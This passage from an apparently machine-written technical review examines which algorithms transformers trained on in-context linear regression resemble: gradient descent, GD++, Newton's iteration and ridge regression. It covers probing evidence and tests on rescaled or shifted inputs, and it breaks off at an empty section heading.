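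Von Oswald and colleagues tested this by comparing whole networks of $K$ layers with $K$ gradient steps. Fu and colleagues instead took a prediction from every layer of one trained network and found the number of solver steps that best matched each prediction.

### Stacked linear attention and GD++

The simplest deep network in the experiments of von Oswald and colleagues applies one layer of linear attention twice, with the same weights. After training, this looped network had a lower loss than two tuned steps of gradient descent. Its predictions aligned well with gradient descent early in training, but less well later.

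A modified method, which they call GD++, fits much better. In the hand-built layer for gradient descent, only the labels change from layer to layer. GD++ also changes every input, including the query:

$$x_j \;\to\; (I - \gamma X^\top X)\,x_j ,$$

where $\gamma$ is a single number. One attention head can make both changes at once.

The new inputs make the next gradient step more effective. Along a direction where $X^\top X$ has eigenvalue $\lambda$, the transformation multiplies the inputs by $1 - \gamma\lambda$, so the eigenvalue becomes $\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$. If the eigenvalues are 1 and 5 and $\gamma = 0.1$, they become 0.81 and 1.25, and the condition number falls from 5 to 1.54. With the best step size for each case, one gradient step reduces the error in both directions by 33 per cent before the transformation and by 79 per cent after it. A one-layer network gains nothing from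 changing its inputs, because no later layer uses them.

With $\gamma$ tuned, GD++ matched the looped network's loss and predictions, and averaging the trained weights with hand-built GD++ weights still worked. Von Oswald and colleagues also extracted $\gamma$ from the trained weights and found values of 0.179, 0.099, 0.056 and 0.029 for prompts with 10, 25, 50 and 100 examples. The explanation predicts this decrease, because the eigenvalues of $X^\top X$ grow with the number of examples. This makes it less likely that GD++ fits only because of its extra parameter.

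As with a single layer, the architecture allows only a small family of methods, and training selected GD++ from that family. Let $S$, $g$ and $q$ be the averages from the previous section, computed from the current inputs and labels. If a head has no preferred input direction, like the training data, it can change an input $x_j$ only by multiples of $Sx_j$ and $y_j g$, and a label $y_j$ only by multiples of $g^\top x_j$ and $q y_j$. GD++ uses only $Sx_j$ and $g^\top x_j$.

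The evidence is weaker for networks with different weights in each layer. A five-layer network aligned almost perfectly with GD++, but only with ten tuned parameters. Averaging its weights with the hand-built ones increased the loss for most random seeds, perhaps because a change of scale in one layer can cancel a change in another. A 12-layer network with four heads per layer and feed-forward parts also closely resembled GD++. Softmax attention and layer normalisation, which standard transformers use, weakened the agreement with gradient descent.

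Some layers may also do something other than a solver step. When von Oswald and colleagues put inputs and labels at separate positions, a two-layer network matched one gradient step, not two. During training, just before the loss dropped, the first layer's output at each position became sensitive to the next position. They interpret this as the first layer copying each label to its input, which leaves only the second layer for the gradient step.

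### Reading a prediction from every layer

Fu and colleagues used the 12-layer softmax transformer and the 20-dimensional noiseless problems of Garg and colleagues. They trained a new output map for each layer, and the predictions improved with depth. For comparison, they trained a ten-layer LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one item at a time. Its first layer predicted as well as its last, so training new output maps does not by itself make predictions improve with depth.

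They compared the layers with gradient descent and with Newton's iteration. Step $k$ of Newton's iteration produces an approximation $M_k$ to the inverse of $X^\top X$, which gives the weight estimate $\hat w_k = M_k X^\top y$.

Between layers 3 and 9, each layer advanced the prediction by about three Newton iterations. The last three layers matched about 21 iterations, by which point both the network and Newton's method had nearly reached the least-squares solution. Gradient descent could also match the later layers closely, but the number of steps it needed grew exponentially with depth. Some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps.

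The cosine similarity between the transformer's errors and the solver's was 0.991 for Newton's iteration and 0.957 for gradient descent. Both scores are high, so they are not enough on their own to show which solver the transformer resembles more. The growth in the number of matching steps is more informative.

The two solvers can pass through the same estimates. If Newton's iteration starts from $M_0 = \eta I$, its estimate after $k$ iterations equals the gradient descent estimate after $2^k$ steps of size $\eta$. In the earlier example of inverting 3 from a guess of 0.1, two Newton iterations reduced the gap from 0.7 to 0.24. Gradient descent with $\eta = 0.1$ multiplies the gap by 0.7 at each step, so it reaches 0.24 at the fourth step. A prediction from one layer could therefore come from either method, but the methods can be distinguished by their rate of progress from layer to layer.

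Fu and colleagues start from a multiple of $X^\top X$ instead, which makes early progress slower in directions with small eigenvalues. By a rough calculation, doubling the equivalent number of gradient steps then takes two Newton iterations rather than one. Three iterations per layer would multiply that number by about 2.8 at each layer, and 21 iterations would correspond to about 1,450 gradient steps.

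### Badly conditioned inputs

Fu and colleagues repeated the comparison on their badly conditioned inputs, which have variance 100 along half of the directions and 1 along the rest. They drew new directions for every prompt, which prevented the network from storing one correction matrix for all prompts the way a single layer of linear attention does.

The final predictions again closely matched 21 Newton iterations, while gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge. A 12-layer network taking one such step per layer could not come close to converging, even with a fixed preconditioner. This is the clearest evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which each layer takes one step of plain gradient descent.

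The result also fits theoretical lower bounds on how quickly gradient-only methods can converge. Fu and colleagues take this as further evidence that the network uses curvature information. Conjugate gradient and limited-memory BFGS, which use only part of that information, converged more slowly than the transformer.

### What a convergence rate can identify

Different calculations can have similar convergence rates. As noted earlier, full BFGS also matched the layers with a linear trend, and GD++ is another candidate. For gradient descent, Newton's iteration and GD++, the remaining error in the weights is a polynomial in $X^\top X$ applied to the true weights. The degree of this polynomial limits how well a method can reduce the error along eigenvectors with large and small eigenvalues at the same time. After five steps, the degree is 5 for gradient descent, 64 for Newton's method with Fu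 and colleagues' initialization, and 121 for GD++, which triples the degree of the transformed $X^\top X$ at each step.

A stack of layers that changes its inputs can therefore progress much faster than plain gradient descent. Fu and colleagues mention a later result by Vladymyrov and colleagues (2024), who found that a variant of gradient descent can mimic Newton's iteration by approximating the inverse implicitly. Von Oswald and colleagues and Fu and colleagues favor algorithms with different names, but their findings conflict less than those names suggest. Both groups reject plain gradient descent as a description of deep networks and find that the layers correct for curvature.

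The trained network also does not use the construction in Fu and colleagues' proof that transformers can implement Newton's iteration. That construction uses $k + 8$ layers for $k$ iterations, so 12 layers would give only four, far short of 21. It also replaces the softmax with a ReLU and lets each position attend to later ones.

Fu and colleagues trained each layer's output map to predict the label, so it extracts the best linear guess available from that layer's state. The network itself may never compute this guess. For example, if a layer stores two partial results in different entries, the output map can add them even though no later layer does. The sequence of predictions therefore measures how much useful information each layer makes available, rather than a solver's running estimate.

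The trend flattens near the end of the network, as it does for any solver that has almost converged, but the transformer's progress also slows while its error is still above zero. Fu and colleagues suggest that training does little to make the last layers precise once the error is small. Liu and colleagues also found that precision levels off as networks get deeper.

### Looking for the intermediate quantities

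If a network runs a known algorithm, some of that algorithm's intermediate results should appear in the network's activations. Akyürek and colleagues looked for two of them, the vector $X^\top y$ and the least squares weight vector, in a transformer trained on 4-dimensional problems. Gradient descent and ridge regression both use $X^\top y$ to estimate the weights.

Akyürek and colleagues used probes, which are small models trained to recover a chosen quantity from a frozen network's activations. Each probe takes a learned weighted average of the activations at different positions, then passes it through either a linear map or a two-layer network. They trained a separate probe for each number of examples and tested the probes on new prompts.

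The probes recovered $X^\top y$ from about layer 7 and the weight vector from about layer 12. This order fits a calculation that first combines inputs with labels and then solves for the weights, but it doesn't distinguish between gradient descent, ridge regression and Newton's iteration, which all do that. The two-layer probe recovered both quantities more accurately than the linear one, so the network seems to encode them nonlinearly, unlike the hand-built networks of Akyürek and colleagues.

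With few examples, the probes read mainly from the position of the most recent label. In the linear-attention construction, that position would contain only one input and its remaining error, which are not enough to recover a 4-dimensional weight vector. The trained softmax network must therefore have gathered information from several examples there.

As a control, Akyürek and colleagues trained a transformer on problems where every entry of $w$ was always 1. This network does not need to learn anything from the examples, and probes recovered $X^\top y$ from it much less accurately. The probe's own power therefore does not fully explain its success on the original network. The control is less useful for probes of the weight vector. With at least four examples, the least squares answer is the same in every control prompt, so a probe could get it right by always giving the same output.

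### Why decoding does not show use

A powerful probe may compute a quantity that the transformer itself has not computed. With one example, $X^\top y$ is $y_1 x_1$ and the least squares weight vector is $y_1 x_1 / \|x_1\|^2$. If an early layer copies $x_1$ to the position of $y_1$, a nonlinear probe can do the multiplication and division itself. The probes' failure on the input layer does not rule this out, because $x_1$ and $y_1$ are still at separate positions there. This explanation is less plausible for longer contexts, because copying should happen early, yet the weight vector became recoverable only around layer 12.

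Later layers may also ignore information that a probe can recover. Only an intervention, such as replacing the gradient descent estimate as described in the first section, can show that the network uses it. Akyürek and colleagues only read the activations with probes, and they call this evidence preliminary.

Suppose the inputs are one-dimensional and there are two prompts, A and B. In prompt A, $\sum x_i^2 = 4$ and $\sum x_i y_i = 4$, so least squares estimates a weight of 1. In prompt B, the sums are 2 and 8, so the estimate is 4. The experimenter runs the network on A but replaces the part of the layer-7 activations that encodes $\sum x_i y_i$ with the corresponding part from B. For a query of 1, the possible results have different meanings:

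- A prediction of 2 means that later layers combined the new sum with A's own inputs, since $8/4 = 2$.
- A prediction of 4 suggests that the replaced part already contained B's finished estimate.
- A prediction of 1 means that later layers did not use the replaced part, or that the network has another copy of the information.

This test is difficult because the encoding is nonlinear, so the experimenter can't change $\sum x_i y_i$ by editing one direction in the activations and leaving the rest alone. Replacing the whole state is easier, but it would also transfer B's value of $\sum x_i^2$, which would make the first two outcomes hard to tell apart.

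Von Oswald and colleagues provide stronger evidence about what their looped networks calculate, because they compared the weights themselves with a construction. In a linear attention network, those weights determine every intermediate step. Fu and colleagues made no similar comparison for the 12-layer softmax network, so the case that it acts as a second-order solver depends on its rate of progress.

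### Do these results apply to language models?

All the networks above were trained only on regression, with an objective that directly rewards learning from the prompt. Language models develop in-context learning from training on ordinary text, without such an objective. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that results from regression networks show what a transformer can do but don't establish what a language model does. The tasks also differ. A regression network can infer $w$ only from its examples, while a language model that translates a word given a few French–English pairs has already learned some French in training. The examples may mainly indicate which task to perform.

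Shen and colleagues tested whether in-context learning resembles gradient descent in LLaMa-7B, a language model from 2023, using four text classification datasets. They either put up to eight labelled examples in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on the same examples. The two methods changed the model's output probabilities differently. The ten most likely words overlapped less between prompting and fine-tuning than between two prompts with the same examples in different orders. Fine-tuning on eight examples gave accuracies of only 0.36 to 0.49, and it took 512 examples to roughly match the accuracy of prompting with a few.

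They also point out that a gradient step on a whole batch gives the same result for any order of the examples, whereas the language model's predictions depend on the order. LLaMa-7B was even more sensitive to order than fine-tuning with optimisers that process examples one at a time. This rules out an exact match with batch gradient descent, though an approximate match could allow some sensitivity to order. The regression networks of Panwar and colleagues also read from left to right, but they had learned to make predictions that barely depended on order.

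They also object, less convincingly, that the hand-built matrices of von Oswald and colleagues are almost all zeros, while those of LLaMa-7B are not. Rotating the coordinates in which a network stores its inputs would fill in the zeros without changing its predictions, so dense weights are not evidence against the construction.

The regression papers propose that the network's activations contain a small implicit model, which the layers update while the real weights stay fixed. Fine-tuning changes the real weights, so it does not quite match this hypothesis. Shen and colleagues tried to approximate the proposed process by fine-tuning only the value matrix of one layer, and again found a clear gap between fine-tuning and in-context learning. But they could not search all the possible sub-models, and they describe the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent as an open hypothesis.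 Their experiments used only text classification, so they do not test whether a language model uses a regression solver when its prompt contains numbers.

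## What would each algorithm do on unfamiliar data?

Tests on familiar prompts often can't distinguish between several algorithms that a network might be implementing. Unfamiliar prompts can, but each candidate needs its own prediction. Predicting only that a real algorithm would keep working is too vague, because least squares is exact on any noiseless problem with enough examples, while gradient descent with an unsuitable step size is not.

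Suppose first that the labels have no noise. Along an eigenvector of $X^\top X$ with eigenvalue $s$, the three textbook algorithms all return the true weight multiplied by a factor:

- Least squares has a factor of $1$ for any $s > 0$.
- Ridge regression has a factor of $s/(s+\lambda)$.
- Gradient descent from zero has a factor of $1-(1-\eta s)^k$ after $k$ steps.

*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) gives the ridge factor, and *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova, 2024) derives the gradient descent factor. If the step size varies, as it might from layer to layer, the power in the gradient descent factor becomes a product of terms $1-\eta_i s$.

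### Larger labels

None of these factors depends on the labels. In all three algorithms, the estimate is $y$ multiplied by a matrix computed from the inputs, so multiplying every label by $\alpha$ multiplies the prediction by $\alpha$. In the worked example from the first section, raising the label from 2 to 6 moves the least squares prediction from 1 to 3, the ridge prediction from 0.667 to 2, and the one-step prediction from 0.5 to 1.5.

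Because this holds for every fixed $\lambda$, $\eta$ and $k$, failing the test rules out all three algorithms without any fitting. It rules them out only as descriptions of the whole calculation from prompt to prediction, because a network could still compute a correct answer internally and distort it in the last layer.

Some variants of these algorithms behave differently. Ridge regression that chooses $\lambda$ by its error on held-out examples isn't linear in the labels, but it passes the scaling test, because scaling the labels multiplies all the held-out errors by the same factor and leaves the choice of $\lambda$ unchanged. Gradient descent can fail the scaling test if it stops once the remaining error reaches a known noise level, a rule that Sonthalia and colleagues call the discrepancy principle, because larger labels then need more steps.

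In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) measure the average size of the predictions after the labels are scaled by $\alpha$, divided by $\alpha$ times their average size before. The ratio stays near 1 for least squares and kernel ridge regression (ridge regression on transformed inputs), but falls well below 1 for their transformers. However, the ratio can be 1 even when individual predictions don't scale by $\alpha$. If two predictions of 1 and 3 become 6 and 2 when the labels double, the ratio is 1 although neither prediction has doubled. Comparing predictions prompt by prompt avoids this. Testing $\alpha = 0.5$ or $-1$ also helps, because unusually large labels can't explain a failure at those values.

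Linearity also implies that, on noiseless problems, multiplying the coefficients by $\alpha$ should multiply the squared error by $\alpha^2$, so the error relative to the size of the labels should stay constant. When Naim and colleagues made the coefficients ten times as large, the squared error of kernel ridge regression with a polynomial kernel rose from 0.000022 to 0.0023, close to the predicted factor of 100.

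### Rescaled inputs

The three algorithms respond differently when the inputs are rescaled. In one dimension, $s$ is $\sum x_i^2$. Let $s = 4$ on familiar prompts, with $\lambda = 1$, $\eta = 0.2$ and $k = 3$. The table gives each estimate as a multiple of the true weight.

| Inputs | $\sum x_i^2$ | Least squares | Ridge regression | Three gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.488 |
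| Familiar | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.992 |
| Doubled | 16 | 1 | 0.941 | 11.65 |

On familiar inputs, gradient descent is almost exact and ridge regression is the least accurate. Doubling the inputs improves ridge regression, because the same penalty now has less effect, but it makes gradient descent diverge. Each gradient step multiplies the remaining error by $1-\eta s$, which changes from 0.2 to −2.2, so the estimate overshoots further with every step.

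The convergence condition from the first section is $s < 2/\eta$. Here $2/\eta$ is 10, and $s$ reaches it when the inputs are 1.58 times their usual size. Doubling the inputs raises the squared error of the estimate from 0.000064 to 113 times the square of the true weight.

The overshoot comes from the step size. Ali and colleagues study gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, where time $t$ corresponds to $k\eta$ in the notation used here. Its factor $1-e^{-ts}$ never exceeds 1. They prove that at $t = 1/\lambda$, gradient flow's expected squared error in the weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression, for any inputs.

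The way the estimate fails also helps identify $k$. One step with $\eta = 0.248$, two steps with $\eta = 0.228$ and three with $\eta = 0.2$ all give about 0.992 on the familiar inputs. On the doubled inputs, they give about 4, −6 and 11.6. For inputs far above the threshold, each further doubling multiplies the error in the estimate by about $4^k$.

Second-order methods can fail in the same way. Newton's iteration needs a starting guess for the inverse of $s$, and a textbook implementation chooses one that suits the matrix. If a network always started from 0.2, three iterations would give the same result as eight gradient steps, which is −548 times the true weight on the doubled inputs.

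Doubling the inputs without changing $w$ also doubles the labels, so a network might fail because of either change. Halving $w$ at the same time keeps the labels the same. The factors in the table don't change, but a network that fails only on large labels should recover.

### The Bayes-optimal predictor

The Bayes-optimal predictor in these comparisons is optimal for the training distribution. It keeps the training assumptions about tasks and noise, so it may no longer be the best predictor when the data change. If the noise is normal with variance $\sigma^2$ and the task weights are normal with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$ each, this predictor is ridge regression with $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$, so it passes the label-scaling test.

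For other tasks, it usually isn't linear in the labels. *Multivariate Priors and the Linearity of Optimal Bayesian Estimators under Gaussian Noise* (2024) reports that, when a quantity is observed with normal noise, its mean given the observation is linear only if its prior is normal. *Functional uniqueness and stability of Gaussian priors in optimal L1 estimation* (2025) states the same result for affine functions, which also allow a constant term. The result carries over to regression with enough examples, because the least squares estimate is then the true weight vector plus normal noise.

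Suppose the training weights are uniform between −1 and 1, and the least squares estimate has a standard error of 0.1. When that estimate is 1, the Bayes-optimal estimate is 0.92, because no training weight exceeds 1. Tripling the labels moves the least squares estimate to 3 but the Bayes-optimal estimate only to 0.995.

Naim and colleagues drew their training coefficients from this range, but without noise. A context that implies a coefficient of 3 therefore has probability zero in training, so the Bayes-optimal prediction is undefined. With even slight noise, the Bayesian estimate of the coefficient would be near 1. A low ratio on their test therefore rules out the three textbook algorithms but not a network that approximates Bayesian prediction.

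Scaling only the query tests all four candidates. Each estimates the weights from the context alone and multiplies them by the query, so doubling the query must double the prediction. This includes the Bayes-optimal predictor for linear tasks, as long as the inputs carry no information about $w$. In the uniform example, the prediction can grow without limit as the query grows, even though the estimated weight is bounded. If a network's output levels off as the query grows, the network is not following any of the four algorithms at those large queries.

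### Predictions by type of change

The next table assumes exact arithmetic. The new prompts have noiseless labels, except in the row on noise, and their inputs span all the dimensions, except in the row on too few examples. The last column describes training with weights drawn independently from the same normal distribution, centred on zero, and with a fixed level of normal noise.

| Change | Least squares | Ridge, fixed $\lambda$ | $k$ gradient steps, fixed $\eta$ | Bayes-optimal for training |
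|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labels × $\alpha$ | Prediction × $\alpha$ | Prediction × $\alpha$ | Prediction × $\alpha$ | Prediction × $\alpha$; usually not for other task distributions |
| Only the query × $c$ | Prediction × $c$ | Prediction × $c$ | Prediction × $c$ | Prediction × $c$ |
| Larger inputs | Exact | Less shrinkage | Diverges with more steps once $\eta s > 2$ | Less shrinkage |
| Smaller inputs | Exact | More shrinkage | Estimate approaches zero for very small inputs | More shrinkage |
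| Inputs along directions absent from training | Exact | Same formula | Same formula | Same formula |
| More noise | No shrinkage | Same shrinkage | Same shrinkage | Shrinkage for the old noise level |
| More examples | Exact | Less shrinkage | Can overshoot if $\eta$ multiplies a summed loss | Less shrinkage |
| Fewer examples than dimensions | Shortest exact fit | Shorter than the shortest exact fit | Approaches the shortest exact fit if the steps converge | Ridge estimate with the training penalty |

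Quadrupling the number of similar examples has the same effect on $s$ as doubling the inputs. If the loss is averaged over the examples, the factor $1/n$ cancels the growth from adding examples. Comparing context lengths therefore requires specifying whether $\eta$ applies to the summed or the averaged loss.

A single layer of linear attention can implement preconditioned gradient descent by storing a preconditioning matrix in its weights. If the training inputs never vary in some direction, they don't determine how the matrix acts in that direction. If the model then failed on new inputs that do vary in that direction, the failure would be evidence against ordinary gradient descent with one step size, but not against the preconditioned version.

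### When the problem itself becomes harder

The correct answer can still be recovered after some changes to the data. Without noise, $d$ linearly independent inputs determine $w$ exactly, however large the inputs, labels or weights are. Naim and colleagues call in-context learning "distribution-independent" only if it predicts accurately from every context that determines the function. Least squares meets that standard for linear functions.

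Nearly parallel inputs still determine the weights, but small errors have a larger effect. With inputs $(1,0)$ and $(1,0.01)$, an error of 0.01 in the second label changes the second weight by 1.

Other changes, such as cutting the context to fewer examples than dimensions, remove information that no method can recover. Noise also limits accuracy. For an algorithm with factor $g$, the expected squared error of the weight along one direction is

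$$(1-g)^2 w^2 + g^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{s} .$$

The first term comes from shrinkage or overshoot, and the second from noise. A penalty that suited the old noise level can balance the two terms badly at a new one.

More dimensions also make a noisy problem harder. With 40 standard normal inputs, the expected error of least squares on a new query, measured against the noiseless answer, is $\sigma^2 d/(39-d)$. Moving from 10 to 20 dimensions roughly triples it, from $0.34\sigma^2$ to $1.05\sigma^2$. A similar rise in a transformer's error is therefore no sign that it has stopped working. A fair test compares the transformer with the best predictor for the new distribution as well as the one for the old distribution.

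### Frozen constants

A trained network that runs gradient descent may store its step size in its weights, and its depth limits the number of steps. These settings stay fixed after training, as does any stored ridge penalty or preconditioning matrix.

A transformer's failure on new data can therefore rule out least squares but still be consistent with an algorithm whose constants are fixed. For example, the losses of von Oswald and colleagues' single attention layer and the tuned gradient step rose together on larger inputs.

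Demir and Doğan use a similar idea to classify changes in the data. They call a model sensitive to a change if its weights would need to be adjusted to match the Bayes-optimal predictor for the new distribution. In their one-layer model, the effects of new tasks or noise levels fade as the context grows, but a change in the input covariance still matters.

Their analysis also suggests a way to test whether one frozen constant explains a network's failure. If it does, resetting that constant should remove the failure. When inputs have $a$ times the variance of the standard normal training inputs, the best correction for long contexts is to divide the attention scores by about $a$. In the example above, doubling the inputs makes $a = 4$, and dividing $\eta$ by 4 brings the estimate back to exactly 0.992 times the true weight.

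Naim and colleagues argue that a standard algorithm's error should depend mainly on whether the context determines the answer, how well conditioned the inputs are and whether the rule has the assumed form. They also argue that an algorithm such as gradient descent should not fail abruptly under moderate changes of scale. This second claim is too strong for larger inputs, since three gradient steps went from almost exact to useless when the inputs doubled. It holds for their main experiment, which enlarges the coefficients but not the inputs. The factor for gradient descent then stays the same, so frozen constants can't explain a sudden rise in relative error.

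Liu and colleagues use the same reasoning when they change the regression targets but keep the eigenvalues of the inputs consistent. Their transformers are brittle under this change, which is evidence against gradient descent with frozen constants as well as against least squares.

A fair test fits each candidate's constants on familiar prompts, holds them fixed, and then compares the candidate's predictions with the network's on new prompts, including the wrong predictions. In one dimension without noise, an estimate above the true weight rules out both least squares and ridge regression with a positive penalty, and the estimate's growth rate can be compared with $4^k$.

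Researchers can also search for prompts on which a transformer and a candidate algorithm should fail together. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) alters inputs to force a chosen wrong prediction from either a transformer or least squares, then gives the same prompt to the other. If the transformer implemented least squares, the attacks should transfer in both directions, but least squares often made very different predictions on prompts designed to fool transformers. To test the frozen-constant explanation, researchers would need to repeat the comparison with ridge regression and gradient descent, using constants fitted beforehand.

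## What happens when the inputs change?

Least squares recovers the true weights from any noiseless context whose inputs span the space, whatever distribution the inputs come from. A transformer that had learnt least squares as a general method should therefore work on unfamiliar inputs. In 2022, Garg and colleagues found that their network mostly did, but in 2025 Hill and colleagues found severe failures in a network with the same architecture. The two groups changed the inputs in different ways, and comparing the test inputs with the training inputs explains most of the disagreement.

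### Shifts that a large transformer tolerates

Garg and colleagues tested their 12-layer network, trained on standard normal inputs in 20 dimensions, on new kinds of prompts without further training. Except in the tests of scale, they kept the average squared length of the inputs at 20, as in training. The table gives squared errors divided by the dimension, so always predicting zero gives an error of 1 on ordinary prompts.

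| Test prompts | 10 examples | 20 examples | 40 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 0.02 | 0.0006 |
| All inputs in a random 10-dimensional subspace | 0.036 | 0.0014 | 0.00057 |
| Context inputs in one orthant | – | 0.062 | 0.004 |
| Query repeats one of the context inputs | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |

The subspace result is impressive because the network's error kept falling between 11 and 19 examples, where neither least squares formula from the first section works. Ten examples determine everything that matters for queries in the subspace, and from the eleventh on, the inputs are linearly dependent. In training, contexts of 20 or fewer examples are almost never linearly dependent. Between 11 and 19 dependent examples, neither $X^\top X$ nor $XX^\top$ has an inverse, so a solver needs a more general procedure.

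Training began with easier, low-dimensional prompts, but this early exposure doesn't seem to explain the network's robustness. Garg and colleagues also trained networks on 20-dimensional inputs from the start, and these were about as robust in most tests and slightly better on inputs with skewed variances.

An orthant is a region where every coordinate has a fixed sign, like a quadrant in two dimensions. All the context inputs came from one orthant, while the query could come from any of about a million. A method that copies labels from nearby inputs does badly on this test, but the network did not. Garg and colleagues describe the network as unaffected, which is a little generous, since its errors were three and seven times those on ordinary prompts. The test also changes the distribution of the context inputs. Inputs from one orthant have a nonzero mean, and the average of $xx^\top$ has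 an eigenvalue of 13.1 along the orthant's diagonal and only 0.36 in the other 19 directions.

The network did worse when the input variances were skewed. The variance along the $i$-th of 20 random directions was proportional to $1/i^2$, so the largest was 400 times the smallest. The network's error matched that of least squares up to 10 examples, then levelled off, while the error of least squares fell to zero. The ten directions with the largest variances account for 97 per cent of the total variance, so a method could reach a low error here without estimating the weights along the other ten well.

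Two tests changed only the query. In one, the query was orthogonal to every context input, so the labels carried no information about the answer. Predicting zero gives an error of 1, and any nonzero prediction adds its own square to that. The network's error was close to 1, so its predictions must have been close to zero. This doesn't help identify the algorithm, because least squares, ridge regression and gradient descent from zero all predict exactly zero. The other test, which repeated a context input as the query, is slightly more informative. A single gradient step would not return that example's label, but looking up the matching input would do as well as least squares.

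Larger networks were usually more robust. Garg and colleagues trained networks with 0.2, 1.2 and 9.5 million parameters on problems with 10 to 50 dimensions, three times each. Extra parameters often reduced the error on skewed and one-orthant prompts considerably, even where they hardly changed the error on ordinary prompts. In 30 or more dimensions, networks that differed only in their random seed had similar errors on ordinary prompts but quite different errors on skewed and one-orthant ones. So a network's error on ordinary prompts does not determine what it computes on other kinds.

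### Rescaled inputs

Changing the size of the inputs did more damage than changing their shape. The theory of a single linear attention layer gives a useful comparison, because it predicts the damage exactly. The trained layer predicts $x_\star^\top\Gamma^{-1}g$, where $\Gamma$ depends on the training covariance $\Lambda$ and $g$ is the average of $y_i x_i$ over the context. If the test inputs have covariance $\Lambda'$, then $g$ is $\Lambda' w$ on average, so the layer's average estimate is

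$$\Gamma^{-1}\Lambda' w .$$

Zhang and colleagues use this kind of calculation to separate harmless changes from harmful ones. If only the query's distribution changes, $\Gamma^{-1}\Lambda$ is still close to the identity for long training prompts, so the prediction stays accurate. If the labels come from a new rule, the layer still approaches the best linear fit. A change in the covariance of the context inputs is harmful, because the layer still applies the inverse that it stored in training.

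With $\Lambda = I$, $d = 20$ and 40 examples, the average estimate is $0.66w$ on familiar inputs. Doubling the inputs multiplies their covariance by 4 and the estimate becomes $2.62w$. Random variation between contexts adds to the error. If the input variance is $c$ times its training value, the expected squared error is

$$1 + \frac{c^2 - 2c}{1.525}$$

times the variance of the labels. At $c = 2$ this equals 1, so inputs only 1.41 times their usual length already make the layer no better than always predicting zero.

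The next table compares this prediction with Garg and colleagues' measurements for 40 examples. The comparison assumes that they divided these errors by the dimension alone, as they do when defining the error elsewhere. Under this assumption, the score for always predicting zero changes with the size of the inputs.

| Inputs multiplied by | ⅓ | ½ | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicting zero | 0.11 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
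| One linear attention layer, calculated | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 25 | 381 |
| 12-layer transformer | 0.30 | 0.013 | 0.0006 | 0.043 | 0.58 |
| Least squares | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On doubled inputs, the transformer's error is about 70 times its usual value but still only 1 per cent of the labels' variance. Most of the increase is not due to the larger labels, since doubling the weights instead gives labels of the same size and an error of just 0.0016. A solver that repeated gradient steps of a fixed size, tuned to converge quickly on familiar inputs, would have diverged on the doubled inputs. The transformer must therefore adjust to the size of the inputs to some extent, and layer normalisation may help it do so.

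More surprisingly, when inputs are a third of their usual size, the network's error is nearly three times that of predicting zero. No textbook algorithm could do this with constants that suit familiar inputs. Ridge regression and gradient descent only shrink the estimate on small noiseless inputs, so their errors stay below that of predicting zero. If the assumption about the division holds, this single result is evidence against least squares, ridge regression and gradient descent with frozen constants. It needs repeating on several networks, though, because results on rescaled inputs varied a lot between random seeds even in 10 dimensions, and larger networks were not clearly better.

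Rescaling only the query hurts accuracy much less. Garg and colleagues report little increase in error for queries between one-sixteenth and twice their usual length.

Hill and colleagues repeated the test, scaling whole prompts by factors from 0.5 to 10. The errors of least squares and ridge regression barely changed, but those of a transformer trained at one scale grew rapidly as the factor moved away from 1.

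### Correcting the scale from outside

Some of these failures are simple to fix. Demir and Doğan analyse an attention layer that is easier to handle mathematically than softmax attention but whose weights also sum to one. Normalising the weights in effect subtracts the mean of the inputs, so this layer avoids the harm that a shift in the mean does to linear attention.

This may explain part of the orthant result. A linear attention layer would multiply the true weights by about 8.6 along the orthant's diagonal and by 0.24 in every other direction, which badly distorts the estimate. Once a layer subtracts the mean, the inputs have the same variance, 0.36, in all 20 directions. The estimate then becomes $0.24w$, which points in the right direction but is too short, and later layers could lengthen it.

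A change in covariance still matters, and for long contexts the correction is to divide the attention scores by about $a$, the new input variance. For $l$ tokens, weights with variance $b$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the best divisor, which Demir and Doğan call the attention temperature, is approximately

$$a + \frac{1}{l}\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{b} + ad\right)$$

for a layer trained on standard normal inputs and weights. In simulations with 50 dimensions, this brought the layer's error under a covariance shift back into line with that of the Bayes-optimal predictor.

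But someone has to know the new variances to calculate the temperature, whereas least squares would estimate them from the context. A single temperature also can't correct for variances that change by different factors in different directions. If one direction now has variance 4 and another 0.25, any temperature that corrects the first weight leaves the second 16 times too small.

### Training on many covariances

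Zhang and colleagues varied the inputs during training by giving each prompt its own input covariance. They prove that training a linear attention layer on these prompts again reaches a global minimum of the loss, but that the resulting layer still fails when the covariance changes even mildly.

A small calculation shows why more varied data cannot help such a layer. Suppose each training prompt multiplies standard normal inputs by 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, so the variance $c$ is 1, 4 or 9. For very long prompts, $g$ is $cw$. The layer multiplies it by one stored number $a$, and the average loss is proportional to the mean of $c(1-ac)^2$. The best choice is

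$$a = \frac{1 + 16 + 81}{1 + 64 + 729} = 0.123 ,$$

which gives the estimates $0.12w$, $0.49w$ and $1.11w$ at the three scales. The layer performs poorly on two of the three scales it was trained on, even with unlimited examples. A correct answer requires dividing by $c$, and a single linear layer can't compute $c$ from the inputs and then divide by it.

Deeper networks can adapt to changed inputs, at least approximately. GD++ and Newton's iteration, the methods that deep networks most resembled earlier, both use the inputs in the prompt to correct the estimate. Zhang and colleagues found that large nonlinear transformers generalised better to new covariances than the one-layer model, especially after training on varied ones. Hill and colleagues trained a transformer on the mixture used in the calculation, with inputs multiplied by 1, 2 or 3. Its errors at unfamiliar scales grew far less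 than those of the transformer trained at one scale. Deep networks therefore seem to be limited mainly by their training data rather than by their architecture, which is what limits the one-layer model.

### Training on half of the directions

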